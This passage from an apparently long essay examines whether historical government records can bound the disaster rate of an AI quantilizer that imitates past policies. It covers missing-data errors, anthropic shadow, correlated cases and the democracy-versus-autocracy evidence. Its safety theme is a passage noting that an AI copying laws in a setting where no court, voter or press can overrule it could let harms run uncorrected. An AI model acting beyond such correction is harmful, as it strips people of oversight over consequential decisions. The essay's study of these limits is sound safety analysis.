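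In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) checked the data and code behind the main tests. Seshat's researchers had marked 490 of the 801 observations, or 61%, as unknown or suspected unknown. Whitehouse and colleagues recoded all of these as known absences of moralizing gods and did not report doing so. Only one of the 12 regions in the main tests, the middle Yellow River valley in China, had a known absence before the first known presence.

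Societies without writing were especially common among the unknowns because the study's definition of moralizing gods required written evidence. In the data, moralizing gods first appear in Hawai'i when Europeans arrived and wrote down Hawaiian beliefs, although Hawaiians probably believed in supernatural punishment well before then, judging by research on Polynesian cultures. In six of the 12 regions, the gods first appear when conquerors or missionaries brought a well-documented religion. The dataset also gave conquered regions the characteristics of the empires that took them over. As a result, three of them seemed to grow from a few thousand people to between 18 and 22 million within a century, which made it look as if complexity had surged just before the gods appeared.

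Beheim and colleagues reran the analysis with three standard treatments of missing data: dropping the unknowns, filling them in by sampling from the known cases, and treating presence and absence as equally likely. Under all three, moralizing gods appeared in far smaller societies than in the original study. In a model that used only the known cases, they likely emerged 600 to 1,400 years before the first record. Even with the original coding, moving the first appearance in each region back by one century, the smallest step in the data, reversed the order of events.

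Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in 2021. In a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, they maintain that fixing the errors does not significantly change their main findings. The question about gods is still in dispute, and six of the critics declared an interest because they work on another historical database. But both sides treat the original handling of missing data as something that needed correcting.

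The same step would be worse in a catalogue of policies, because it would hide harm. Suppose that 61% of the outcomes in a catalogue of 1,000 policies are unknown, as in the religious data, and that 4 of the 390 policies with known outcomes ended in disaster.

| Treatment of the 610 unknown outcomes | Disaster rate | Ceiling at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as harmless | 0.4% | 4% |
| Leave them out | 1.0% | 10% |
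| Give each an even chance of disaster | 30.9% | No limit |
| Count them all as disasters | 61.4% | No limit |

Counting policies with unknown outcomes as harmless makes the AI look two and a half times as safe as leaving them out does, and the difference comes only from missing records. Giving those policies even odds of catastrophe is no more neutral, since it assumes that half of them were catastrophes.

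### The disaster that nobody could record

No government on record has ended humanity, but if one had, nobody would be left to read the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the range of past catastrophes that nobody would have survived or evolved to observe.

Imagine 20 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that only one planet in ten survives. Ten planets suffer the catastrophe and one of those survives, so 11 planets still have inhabitants. Only one of these 11, or 9%, has the catastrophe in its past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the true probability of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is

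PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Whatever the value of P, this share approaches zero as Q does. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history cannot be used to estimate the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from humanity's survival. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe is either 50% or 5% per century, that both are initially equally likely, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each catastrophe. Suppose also that the historical record covers ten centuries and contains no catastrophe. Given that people are alive to read it, such a record is only about 2.5 times as likely under the low risk as under the high one, so it seems to be weak evidence. But humanity was also about 250 times as likely to survive those ten centuries under the low risk. Together, the two facts favour the low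 risk by about 600 to 1, which is the same ratio that an observer in no danger would get from the record alone.

The disagreement is over whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Thomas gives the example of ten people on a Mediterranean diet who have all reached 100. Their ages are very good evidence that the diet is healthy if a researcher picked them when they were young, but no evidence if the researcher went looking for centenarians. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the second group. Thomas argues that a Martian, whose existence never depended on events on Earth, should reach the same estimate of Earth's risks as a human. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, had already argued against correcting for the effect, though its author was extremely uncertain. *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) accepts the effect but estimates that in most plausible cases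 it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years.

Thomas has the better argument, since what people should believe depends on their evidence, which includes their own survival. But Thomas's result holds for long records, and the relevant record is short. Governments have had nuclear weapons only since 1945. If they had run a 3.7% risk of ending humanity each year, humanity would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of surviving the 80 years since. Ćirković and colleagues, who wrote mainly about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, add that deep history is generally little help with dangers that humans create. A builder who found no extinctions in the catalogue and divided zero by q would get a meaningless ceiling of zero. Policies that could plausibly end humanity therefore need a separate prohibition, whatever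 the record shows.

### Correcting the sample

The simplest way to correct snapshot bias is to sample by founding date. The builder lists every state founded in some period and follows each one to its end, so a state that lasted 12 years counts the same as an empire that lasted 1,000. States that still exist can stay in the sample, because survival analysis can use how long they have lasted so far. The method needs reliable dates, but these are often a matter of judgement. Resilience points out that Crusaders partitioned Constantinople in 1204 and the Turks took it in 1453, and either date could count as the end of the Byzantine Empire. Sampling by founding date also cannot recover a state whose founding nobody recorded.

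If the builders already have a biased list, they can correct it with inverse-probability weights, dividing each case's weight by its chance of getting onto the list. In the snapshot example, a short-lived state was one-sixth as likely to appear as a long-lived one, so it gets six times the weight, which makes the two kinds count equally again. Poulsen and DeDeo (2023), in *Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model*, recommend this kind of reweighting for religious groups. They note that archives and field reports often show that a group existed even when they contain nothing else about it, so researchers can estimate how many groups are missing from their data.

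Reweighting fails when the chance of inclusion is zero, as it is for a polity that left no trace, and gives erratic results when the chance is small. If one steppe confederation in a hundred left usable records, it would get a hundred times the normal weight, and one khan's eccentric decision would stand in for those of 99 lost governments. Builders could cap such weights, but that would bring back some of the original bias.

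Where a record has gaps, builders should at least code "unknown" separately from "absent". Seshat had such codes and the retracted study still went wrong, so they help only builders who would otherwise forget the distinction. Builders should also report the disaster rate under the most and least favourable assumptions, as in the table above. When most outcomes are unknown, the range will be too wide to guide a choice of q, but it will still show how uncertain the rate is.

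Modelling the missing values can narrow the range. Poulsen and DeDeo did this for 407 religious groups from the Bronze Age to the present. They reject three common shortcuts. Filling every gap with "no" treats missing evidence as evidence of absence. Filling gaps with the most common answer makes unfamiliar cultures look like familiar ones. Splitting each gap evenly between "yes" and "no" treats the researcher's ignorance as inconsistency within the culture.

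Poulsen and DeDeo's method keeps every possible completion of a record and gives each a probability. A policy record might show that a kingdom kept public granaries and had no grain tax, but not whether it controlled prices or provided famine relief. These two unknown yes-or-no answers allow four combinations. The model weights each combination by how well it fits the patterns among the other cases, and updates the weights as its estimate of those patterns improves. The number of combinations doubles with each unknown answer, so they do the exact calculation only for records with fewer than ten gaps. The records of many early polities would have far more than ten.

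A model of this kind also learns mostly from governments that kept better records. If a regime burned its files because they described a massacre, the gap is a sign of harm, and a model that fills it with data from better-documented regimes will underestimate that harm. Builders can test how much this matters by assuming that undocumented policies were two, five or ten times as likely to end in disaster, and checking whether the ceiling is still tolerable.

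### Whether survival shows good policy

Some builders might reject these corrections on principle. They could argue that long-lived states deserve their extra weight because a state that lasted 500 years must have done something right.

Luck explains much of the difference in how long empires last. On Ciliberti's curve, 37% of empires would last at least 300 years even if all of them governed equally well. Survival also depends on a state's strength relative to its neighbours. The Korean Empire, another of the shortest-lived on Ciliberti's list, ended when Japan annexed it in 1910, so its short life is poor evidence against its domestic policy.

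States can also last by treating people badly. The Roman Empire, among the five longest-lived on the list, conquered and enslaved people on a vast scale. Resilience cites a calculation that wealth inequality in the late western empire had reached three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, and notes that the collapse of some states left most people better off. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) found that, among regimes of the last two centuries, full autocracies and full democracies were both more likely to persist than those in between.

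The objection is right that a policy that brings a state down within ten years is usually a bad one to copy, because collapse can mean war, hunger and the loss of public order. Builders can record when and how each state ended as one outcome among several, instead of using its lifespan to decide how much weight it gets. They would need to look well beyond the first few decades. If Scheffer and colleagues are right that states become more fragile over about two centuries, a farming policy that slowly exhausts the soil could look successful for 150 years.

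## Estimating how many independent cases history contains

Even a complete list of governments, including short-lived states, would contain less evidence than its length suggests, because governments copy laws from their neighbours, impose their own on the peoples they conquer, and keep much of what earlier regimes left behind. An AI developer who counts every copy as a separate decision will be too sure of how governments usually behave and how rarely they cause disasters.

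### Galton's problem

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the English anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to find which customs occurred together. For example, 22 peoples both named parents after their children and had husbands live with their wives' families, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Tylor took such patterns as signs of causes that acted on all of humanity.

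The statistician Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the paper, objected that two cultures may share a custom because one borrowed it from the other or because both inherited it from a common ancestor (Eff, 2001, *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?*). *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) cites Galton's description of such customs as duplicate copies of one original. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

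Duplicates can leave an average unchanged. If a builder added nine exact copies of each state to a list of 20 unrelated states, the disaster rate would stay the same. But the list of 200 would contain no more evidence than the list of 20, and a builder who didn't know about the copying would trust it far too much.

### Choosing societies with little in common

Anthropologists first tried to solve the problem by picking societies that were largely independent of one another. The best-known result is Murdock and White's *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* (1969), which contains 186 societies drawn from more than 1,250. Murdock had already sorted these into 200 "provinces" of related cultures. He and White generally took the best-described society from each province, and skipped 14 provinces that were too similar to others. They tied each society to a place and a date, such as Rome in 110 CE. They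 also left out eight European colonizing peoples, including the English, French and Spaniards, because these had influenced the cultures of the peoples they ruled.

Murdock and White then measured how much resemblance remained. They arranged the 186 societies in a line, placing each as nearly as possible between the two closest to it in geography and culture. They compared each society with the next one, then with the one after that, and so on. Resemblance in language, economy, political organization and rules of descent combined fell to the level of chance only at a distance of nine places. A sample free of historical influence could therefore contain no more than about 20 societies, which they considered too few for reliable statistics.

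Eff later tested 1,700 of the variables recorded for these societies, about 10% of which would show a resemblance by chance. Societies that were close together resembled each other on 44% of the variables, and societies with related languages did so on 43%. For variables on political organization, the figures were 67% and 72%. Societies therefore seem to borrow or inherit government more than most other parts of social life, which would make independent examples of it harder to find.

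The sample would also make a poor list of governments, since 79 of its 186 societies had no state and only 34 belonged to large states. Its sampling method is more useful than its list of societies to someone building a reference set. Seshat also scatters its sampling areas, which makes neighbouring ones less alike, though one empire can cover several of them.

Drawing societies at random doesn't make them independent cases. The encyclopedia entry *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* criticizes researchers who thought it did. A random draw ensures that the choice of one society doesn't affect the choice of the next, but if most of the societies on the list are related, most of those in the sample will be too. *The Use of Cross-Cultural Research Methodology in the Study of Deep History* concludes that shared history has too much influence for any sampling method to remove. It adds that researchers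 should count membership in the same empire or world religion as a link between societies, as well as proximity and related languages.

### Treating cultures like related species

The alternative is to keep the related cases and model how they are related. Biologists do this when they compare species, because two finches may have similar beaks only because they inherited them from a common ancestor. With a phylogeny, or family tree, researchers can estimate how much close relatives should resemble each other and count only the differences that relatedness doesn't explain as new evidence. Bromham and colleagues argue that researchers who leave out this correction make an extreme assumption of their own, that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

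They applied this approach to the theory that societies with more infectious disease become more conformist and authoritarian. Using data on 50 states, they controlled for relatedness and distance and found that the association earlier studies had reported between parasites and democracy was weak or absent.

Cultures fit a family tree less well than species do. Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that few reliable trees of cultures exist and that some histories are too intertwined for a branching diagram. For example, Japan's civil code of the 1890s drew on both French and German models, which a tree that gives each branch a single parent can't show.

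Geographic distance is an imperfect measure of how closely governments are related. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) finds that many standard corrections, which assume that nearby places resemble each other more than distant ones, still badly misjudge the uncertainty. It instead uses many outcomes to infer which places are correlated. An AI's builder could similarly check which governments tend to make the same choices across taxation, policing, schooling and trade, and treat those governments as related regardless of distance or language.

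### How often researchers ignore the links

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited studies that compared nations, half on economic development and half on cultural values. They found that 42% of the development studies and 8% of the values studies included at least one attempt to control for links between nations. The 100 studies contained 4,308 separate analyses, and they estimated that only 5% of those on development and 1% of those on values included such a control. Controls had not become more common since the 1990s, and they were no more common in prestigious journals than elsewhere.

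They then ran simulations to see how often this would produce a false discovery. They created data for 236 nations with two variables that had no effect on each other, but made nearby nations, or nations with related languages, similar on both. A standard test should find a relationship in such data about 5% of the time. When proximity or related languages accounted for 80% of the variation in both variables, an ordinary regression found a relationship in 77% of the datasets based on proximity and 36% of those based on language.

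Most of the usual remedies did little to reduce false positives. When geographical links were strong, the false positive rate stayed above 50% with controls for latitude, longitude or language family, and was 35% with controls for continent. Comparing each nation with the average of its neighbours within 2,000 kilometres lowered the rate to 6%, but often missed real relationships of moderate size. A model that estimated how similarity declines with distance was a better compromise. Its false positive rate was 23% under strong geographical links, but it found at least 80% of the moderate relationships. For cultural links, a model based on the relatedness of languages eliminated false positives.

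In an online tutorial, Claessens demonstrates the distance model on 36 simulated nations. Two variables have a correlation of 0.48, and an ordinary regression finds a clear relationship between them. But the regression counts Sweden and Finland as two pieces of evidence, although they are closer to one because they have almost the same values on both variables. The distance model gives each nation its own adjustment and assumes that neighbours have similar adjustments. These adjustments account for much of the pattern, so the estimated slope falls from 0.55 to 0.32 and its plausible range, −0.13 to 0.74, now includes zero.

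Finally, Claessens and colleagues applied these models to 12 published findings. Six lost their support because the plausible range then included zero. Four of the six were about economic development and two about values. They point out that this doesn't refute the original studies, because they mostly reanalysed simple correlations and not the fuller models that the studies also reported. Twelve findings are also too few to estimate what share of the literature is wrong. But a builder who used published research to decide which policies are safe would have to redo much of it.

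One reanalysis bears on the argument that long-lived states deserve extra weight. Hershfield and colleagues had found that older countries scored better on an index of environmental performance. When Kuppens and Pollet (2014) repeated the analysis in *Mind the level* with a control for world region, the effect of a country's age shrank by 54% and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent benefit of age may have been a difference between regions.

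### Calculating the effective number of cases

The effective number of cases is the number of fully independent cases that would carry as much information as the related cases at hand. Suppose there are n cases in clusters of equal size m, and that any two cases in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number is then

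n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, the formula gives n. If ρ is 1, it gives n/m, the number of clusters.

A 2024 paper in *Nature* estimated the economic damage from climate change by dividing countries into regions, about 20 per country on average. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found that the regional growth that the paper's model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. By the formula, 20 such regions are worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65), or about 1.5 independent cases. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the paper's results were no longer statistically significant.

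Schötz also points out that correlation in the unexplained part of the outcomes reduces the evidence in such a model, while correlation in the inputs doesn't by itself have this effect. Thirty countries that copied the same banking law still provide something like thirty tests of it if their banks fail because of local mistakes, but closer to one if their banks fail only in a worldwide panic. To choose ρ for a limit on disasters, builders therefore need to know how strongly disasters are correlated, which they can't learn just by counting copied laws.

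Unequal weights also reduce the effective number. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for this is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. If all the weights are equal, it gives n. In the earlier example of an empire of 80 million people and twenty small states of 1 million each, weighting by population leaves the equivalent of only 1.6 cases out of 21, because the empire dominates. Weighting by the square root of population leaves 8.4.

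The same formula gives the number of independent cases left after correcting for lost records. If the steppe confederation that stands in for its lost neighbours has a weight of 100, and 99 other polities each have a weight of 1, the 100 polities count as about 4 independent cases.

### What a small number of cases does to the guarantee

Suppose a builder has records of 200 nations, with no disaster in any of them. The true disaster rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of finding no disaster in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. This limit is roughly 3/n, or about 1.5% for 200 independent nations.

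Suppose, for illustration, that the 200 nations form ten clusters of 20 and that ρ is 0.5. The effective number is then 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19, and the upper limit on the disaster rate rises to about 15%. The quantilizer's guarantee multiplies the disaster rate by 1/q, so with q at 0.1 the limit becomes 150%. Because a rate can't exceed 100% anyway, the guarantee rules nothing out.

| Correlation within clusters (ρ) | Effective number of cases | 95% upper limit on the disaster rate | Ceiling at q = 0.1 |
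|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 4.3% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 15% | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | No limit |

These limits are approximate because the formula for clusters describes the precision of an average and isn't specific to rare events. In a different model, each cluster has its own disaster rate, and the rates vary enough to produce the same correlation of 0.5. The upper limit is then about 8% and the ceiling about 80%, which no government should accept either.

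Adding nations to the existing clusters would hardly help. With ρ at 0.5, a cluster of any size counts as no more than two independent cases. Doubling every cluster to 40 nations raises the effective number of cases only from 19.0 to 19.5, whereas doubling the number of clusters raises it to 38. A builder should therefore spend research money on unfamiliar traditions of government before adding detail on familiar ones.

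Making the AI more cautious does not solve the problem. Even at q = 1, where the AI only imitates past governments, the limit on the disaster rate is 15%. To promise a disaster rate of at most 1% with q at 0.1, a builder would need about 3,000 independent cases without a disaster. Real history supports a weaker promise than this example does, because it contains many disasters.

Governments may be much less dangerous than a high upper limit allows. The true rate might be 0.1%, and a builder may have good reasons from economics or public health to think so. But the guarantee would then rest on those reasons, and the historical count would add little to it.

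### Finding more evidence in the same history

The calculation treats each nation as a single case, but a government makes thousands of decisions. How much information these add depends on the correlation between them, ρ. If ρ is 0.01, 1,000 decisions by one government are equivalent to about 91 independent cases. Twenty unrelated governments with 1,000 decisions each, at the same correlation, would provide about 1,800 cases, and if none ended in disaster, the ceiling at q = 0.1 would be about 1.6% per decision. If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 decisions by one government are equivalent to only two independent cases.

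The low figure is plausible for building permits or school timetables, where most failures have local causes. The higher one is more likely for wars, purges and famines, because a single ruler or ideology can cause all of them. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions where a guarantee matters least. Even for those, the ceiling applies to each decision separately, so the expected number of disasters still grows with every decision the AI makes.

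States that arose separately provide much more evidence than their number suggests. In the illustration, a 21st nation added to one of the clusters contributes 0.004 of an independent case, while a state with no links to any other contributes one full case. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that farming villages developed independently in about a dozen regions, and that broadly similar processes of urbanization followed in many parts of the Old and New Worlds. If each region counted as one case and none showed a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate would still be 22%, so these cases alone can't support a guarantee.

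Early and isolated states can show whether a policy works outside the tradition that invented it. Both the Inca and Chinese states kept large public stores of food, and neither could have copied the other. That is better evidence for public granaries than their adoption by ten neighbouring kingdoms would be. But early and isolated states tend to have left few records, and much of what historians know about Inca government comes from its Spanish conquerors.

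Modern governments, by contrast, have good records but are only weakly independent of one another. Claessens and colleagues list flight networks, social media and a shared history of colonialism among the links that their models leave out. In Schötz's figures, the average correlation in unexplained growth was about zero between regions of different countries, but 0.30 between regions of different European Union countries. It was only 0.17 between regions less than 1,000 kilometres apart in different countries, so a shared economic zone seems to link places more strongly than closeness does. These figures are for growth rather than policy, but policies are linked even more directly, since a single EU directive can enter the law of 27 countries.

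Murdock and White had already tried to avoid this convergence by generally choosing the earliest date for which they had a satisfactory description of each society. They had limited success because most of the descriptions were recent. The current edition of the data, *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'* (Murdock and White, 2025), dates only 5% of the entries to before 1800 and about 65% to 1900 or later.

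## Democracies only, or every kind of regime

Builders who want a low disaster rate could use only democracies as the reference. They would first need a list of democracies, and existing lists differ even on the United States.

### How political scientists classify regimes

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds of attributes. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) used these scores to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no real multiparty elections for its chief executive or its legislature. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are unfair or the country lacks the freedoms that would make them meaningful, such as a free press. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections and enough of those freedoms. A liberal democracy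 also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, and it protects individual liberties.

The boundary between autocracy and democracy is numerical. A democracy must score above 2 out of 4 for multiparty elections, above 2 out of 4 for free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these totals for the end of 2025:

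| Type of regime | Countries | Share of countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 17% | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 31% | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 32% | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 20% | 28% |

Democracies would make up about half of the reference distribution if a builder gave every current government equal weight, but about a quarter if the builder weighted governments by population. Much of the difference comes from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people and which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy. The true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95, because thirteen governments classified as democracies and eight classified as autocracies are close to the boundary.

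The main alternative is the Polity score, which runs from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to +10 for a consolidated democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* classifies countries at +6 or above as democracies, at −6 or below as autocracies, and in between as "anocracies", or mixed regimes. The data cover 1800 to 2018, and updates have stalled since the project lost its US government funding in 2020. In a later notice, the Center for Systemic Peace scores the United States at 0 from January 2025 and no longer considers it a democracy. Nord and colleagues also report a steep decline there but still list the country as an electoral democracy.

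Lührmann and colleagues found that their classification of regimes disagreed with other leading datasets on only 7% to 12% of country-years. But when a large country's classification is disputed, a builder who excludes all autocracies would have to include or discard all of that country's recent laws because of a small difference in its score.

### Famine

Sen (1999) argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Governments can usually prevent famine deaths, for example by creating jobs so that poor people can buy food, and a government that faces elections, opposition parties and newspapers has a strong reason to do so. Nearly 30 million people died in China's famine between 1958 and 1961 while the government kept its disastrous policies. Sen blames the absence of any opposition party or free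 newspaper that could have challenged those policies.

In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (2007), Plümper and Neumayer tested the claim on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. They counted 35 famines with recorded deaths. The nine in democracies killed about 43,000 people on average, and the 26 in autocracies about 82,000. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democracies, so deadly famines were only a little rarer in democracies.

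One famine in each group greatly raised that group's average. Sudan's famine of 1988 killed about 250,000 people under an elected government, and Bangladesh's famine of 1974 killed about 1.5 million under a government that Plümper and Neumayer count as autocratic. Without these two, the averages fall to roughly 17,000 deaths for democracies and 25,000 for autocracies. After controlling for income, civil war and several other factors, Plümper and Neumayer still found lower famine mortality in more democratic countries, although the evidence was weaker when they measured democracy with Polity scores than with another index. The comparison probably understates famine deaths in autocracies, because the sample omits North Korea's famine of the 1990s for lack of data.

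Plümper and Neumayer attribute the difference to whose support a government needs. An autocrat can protect a small elite and leave everyone else to starve, while an elected government usually has to help far more people. But an elected government may do little for a group whose support it doesn't need. Before an election in the Indian state of Bihar, the state government refused to declare a famine, and official figures for 1966 and 1967 imply between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths.

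The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* compares famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression. Most famines, and especially the largest, occurred where expression was restricted. The exceptions were mostly in states too weak to respond or among minorities with little political influence. Sen's claim is therefore a good guide to the scale of famines, though it does not hold in every case.

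### Mass killing

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed about 2 million of these deaths to democracies. Many of the underlying estimates are unreliable, and a few regimes, chiefly those of Stalin, Mao and Hitler, account for most of the total. The figures are strong evidence that the worst killers were autocracies, but they are a poor guide to how a typical autocracy behaves. Rummel later raised his total to about 262 million and attributed 50 million of those deaths to rule by colonial powers, several of which had elected parliaments at home.

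Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) examines 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. Among countries already in crisis, autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to reach that point. This comparison is fairer than Rummel's totals because an enormous massacre counts no more than a smaller one.

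Elections mainly protected people who could vote from both famine and mass killing. Colonial subjects and unpopular minorities had much less protection. An AI that learned only from democracies might therefore be fairly safe for the citizens of the country that used it and more dangerous for everyone else.

### Growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries tend to democratize after a fall in GDP, which makes a simple comparison misleading, so the study compared countries with similar recent economic histories. A separate test used the regional waves in which democracy spreads, since a country caught up in one may democratize for reasons unconnected with its own economy. Both approaches suggest that a country's GDP per person is 20% to 25% higher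 25 years after a transition to democracy than it would otherwise have been. A 20% gain over 25 years is about 0.7% a year.

Many earlier studies found no benefit to growth, and Sen thought in 1999 that democracy and growth might have no clear relationship in either direction. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the fall in GDP before transitions to democracy, which most earlier researchers did not account for. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Causes Growth* (2021), average growth since 1800 has also been higher in democracies, except between 1900 and 1939.

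A quantilizer picks from the top of a ranking, so the spread of results matters as well as the average. The fastest-growing economies include autocracies such as Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and China after its market reforms, and many of the worst economic collapses also happened in autocracies. One reason is that an autocracy's results depend more on who is in charge. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that when a national leader died of illness or in an accident, growth often changed in autocracies but not detectably in democracies.

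Suppose average growth is 2% in both groups, but the standard deviation is 2 percentage points among democracies and 4 among autocracies. If the two groups have equal weight and q is 0.1, about 86% of the AI's choices will come from autocracies. Some of those policies will have succeeded only by luck, and others may have caused harms that growth figures omit. The Loop's *Playing the long game* gives the example of an autocracy that builds a giant dam, which powers its factories but displaces millions of people.

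### Why reported results favour dictatorships

Autocracies also exaggerate their growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase with economic activity and is hard to fake. The data cover 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that they overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

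Overstating growth by 35% can change a quantilizer's choices by much more than 35%. Suppose a catalogue holds 1,000 policies from democracies and 1,000 from autocracies, and that true growth under each set is spread evenly between 0% and 4%. Democracies report growth accurately, and autocracies multiply the true figure by 1.35. An AI with q at 0.1 picks from the 200 policies with the highest reported growth, all of which come from autocracies. If autocracies also reported accurately, half would come from democracies.

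The AI would never choose a democratic policy, so the builders would lose the safety they expected from including democracies. They might not notice, because average true growth among the 200 policies would be 3.6%, close to the 3.8% they would get with honestly reported figures.

Dividing every autocracy's growth by 1.35 would still leave the worst exaggerators too high in the ranking, because the amount of exaggeration varies. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), finds more exaggeration in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country loses eligibility for foreign aid. In an interview for the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says autocracies mostly inflate public investment and government consumption, and avoid inflating trade figures, which other countries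 can check.

Builders should therefore rank policies by results that outsiders can verify, such as trade that both countries recorded or crops visible from space. They should be equally careful with records of harm, because the World Peace Foundation reports that authorities almost everywhere try to block or manipulate the work of famine monitors. If a government inflates its growth and hides its famines, its policies will look more successful and safer than they were.

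### The case for admitting only democracies

On this evidence, democracies have fewer of the worst disasters, grow at least as fast, and report statistics more honestly. Their citizens also have some say in policy, which matters to anyone who thinks a government's choices deserve imitation only if the people governed could have rejected them.

Democracies can also correct mistakes, since voters can remove a government and its successor can repeal its laws. In a catalogue with one entry for each year a policy was in force, a mistake that a parliament reverses within a year appears once, while China's policies during the famine appear three times.

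The low disaster rate of democracies is a good guide to an AI's own rate only if courts, voters and journalists can still challenge what the AI does. A risky law may have done little harm in a democracy because newspapers reported the first problems and parliament amended it. If an AI copies the law into a setting where nobody can overrule the AI, the same problems could continue uncorrected.

### The case against

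A democracies-only rule may well make the AI safer, but it leaves too few cases to prove it. Even if all 31 liberal democracies had spotless records and were completely independent of one another, the 95% upper limit on their disaster rate would be about 9%, which gives a ceiling of 92% at q = 0.1. Admitting all 87 democracies lowers the ceiling only to 34%. The real figures would be higher, because the regional waves used in Acemoglu and colleagues' study show that countries do not become democracies independently.

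Most democracies are also recent. V-Dem counts only 36 in 1975. A builder can extend the list further back in time by relaxing the definition, as scholars have done. Lührmann and colleagues describe one dataset that requires only that a majority of men can vote, and another that requires only that 10% of the population can. By the first standard, Switzerland was a democracy long before 1971, when women gained the vote in national elections.

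Under a looser definition of democracy, the reference would include laws that few people would now want an AI to imitate. An elected US Congress passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which led to the expulsion of Native American nations from their lands, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Britain had an elected parliament in 1943, when about 3 million people died in the Bengal famine. Sen's claim excludes that famine because India was not independent, but British officials still made the decisions.

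To address this, builders could classify each policy by whether the people who had to live under it could vote. Britain's domestic budget for 1943 would count as democratic, because the adults it affected could vote. Its food policy in Bengal would count as autocratic. So would the Fugitive Slave Act, since enslaved people had no vote. This is more consistent than giving a whole country one label, but it excludes nearly every law from before women's suffrage, which worsens the shortage of cases.

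A ban on autocracies could also remove useful policies, but only those that no democracy ever tried. Compulsory health insurance would remain, for example, because many democracies adopted it after Germany introduced it in 1883. Germany's chancellor at the time, Otto von Bismarck, answered to the emperor and not to parliament. Some of the policies lost may be good, but voters had a chance to copy them and did not, which is weak evidence against them.

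### Political meritocracy

The political theorist Daniel Bell argues that unelected governments can also deserve imitation. In *The China Model* (2015), he defends political meritocracy, a system that selects leaders for ability and virtue. Bell argues that many voters know little about policy, and that foreigners and future generations have no vote even though they may suffer much of the harm a policy does. He favours elections for local government and selection by merit for national leaders, who would first have to pass examinations and prove themselves in lower offices.

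Democracies have offered little protection to people without a vote, so the point about foreigners and future generations is a good one. But a meritocratic government has no electoral reason to protect them either, and it has less reason to protect its own citizens. Bell concedes that China's government falls well short of his ideal, and he treats corruption, entrenched elites and doubtful legitimacy as serious problems. His critics reply that he compares an idealized meritocracy with democracy as it is, and that rulers who judge their own merit will tend to conclude that they are qualified to rule.

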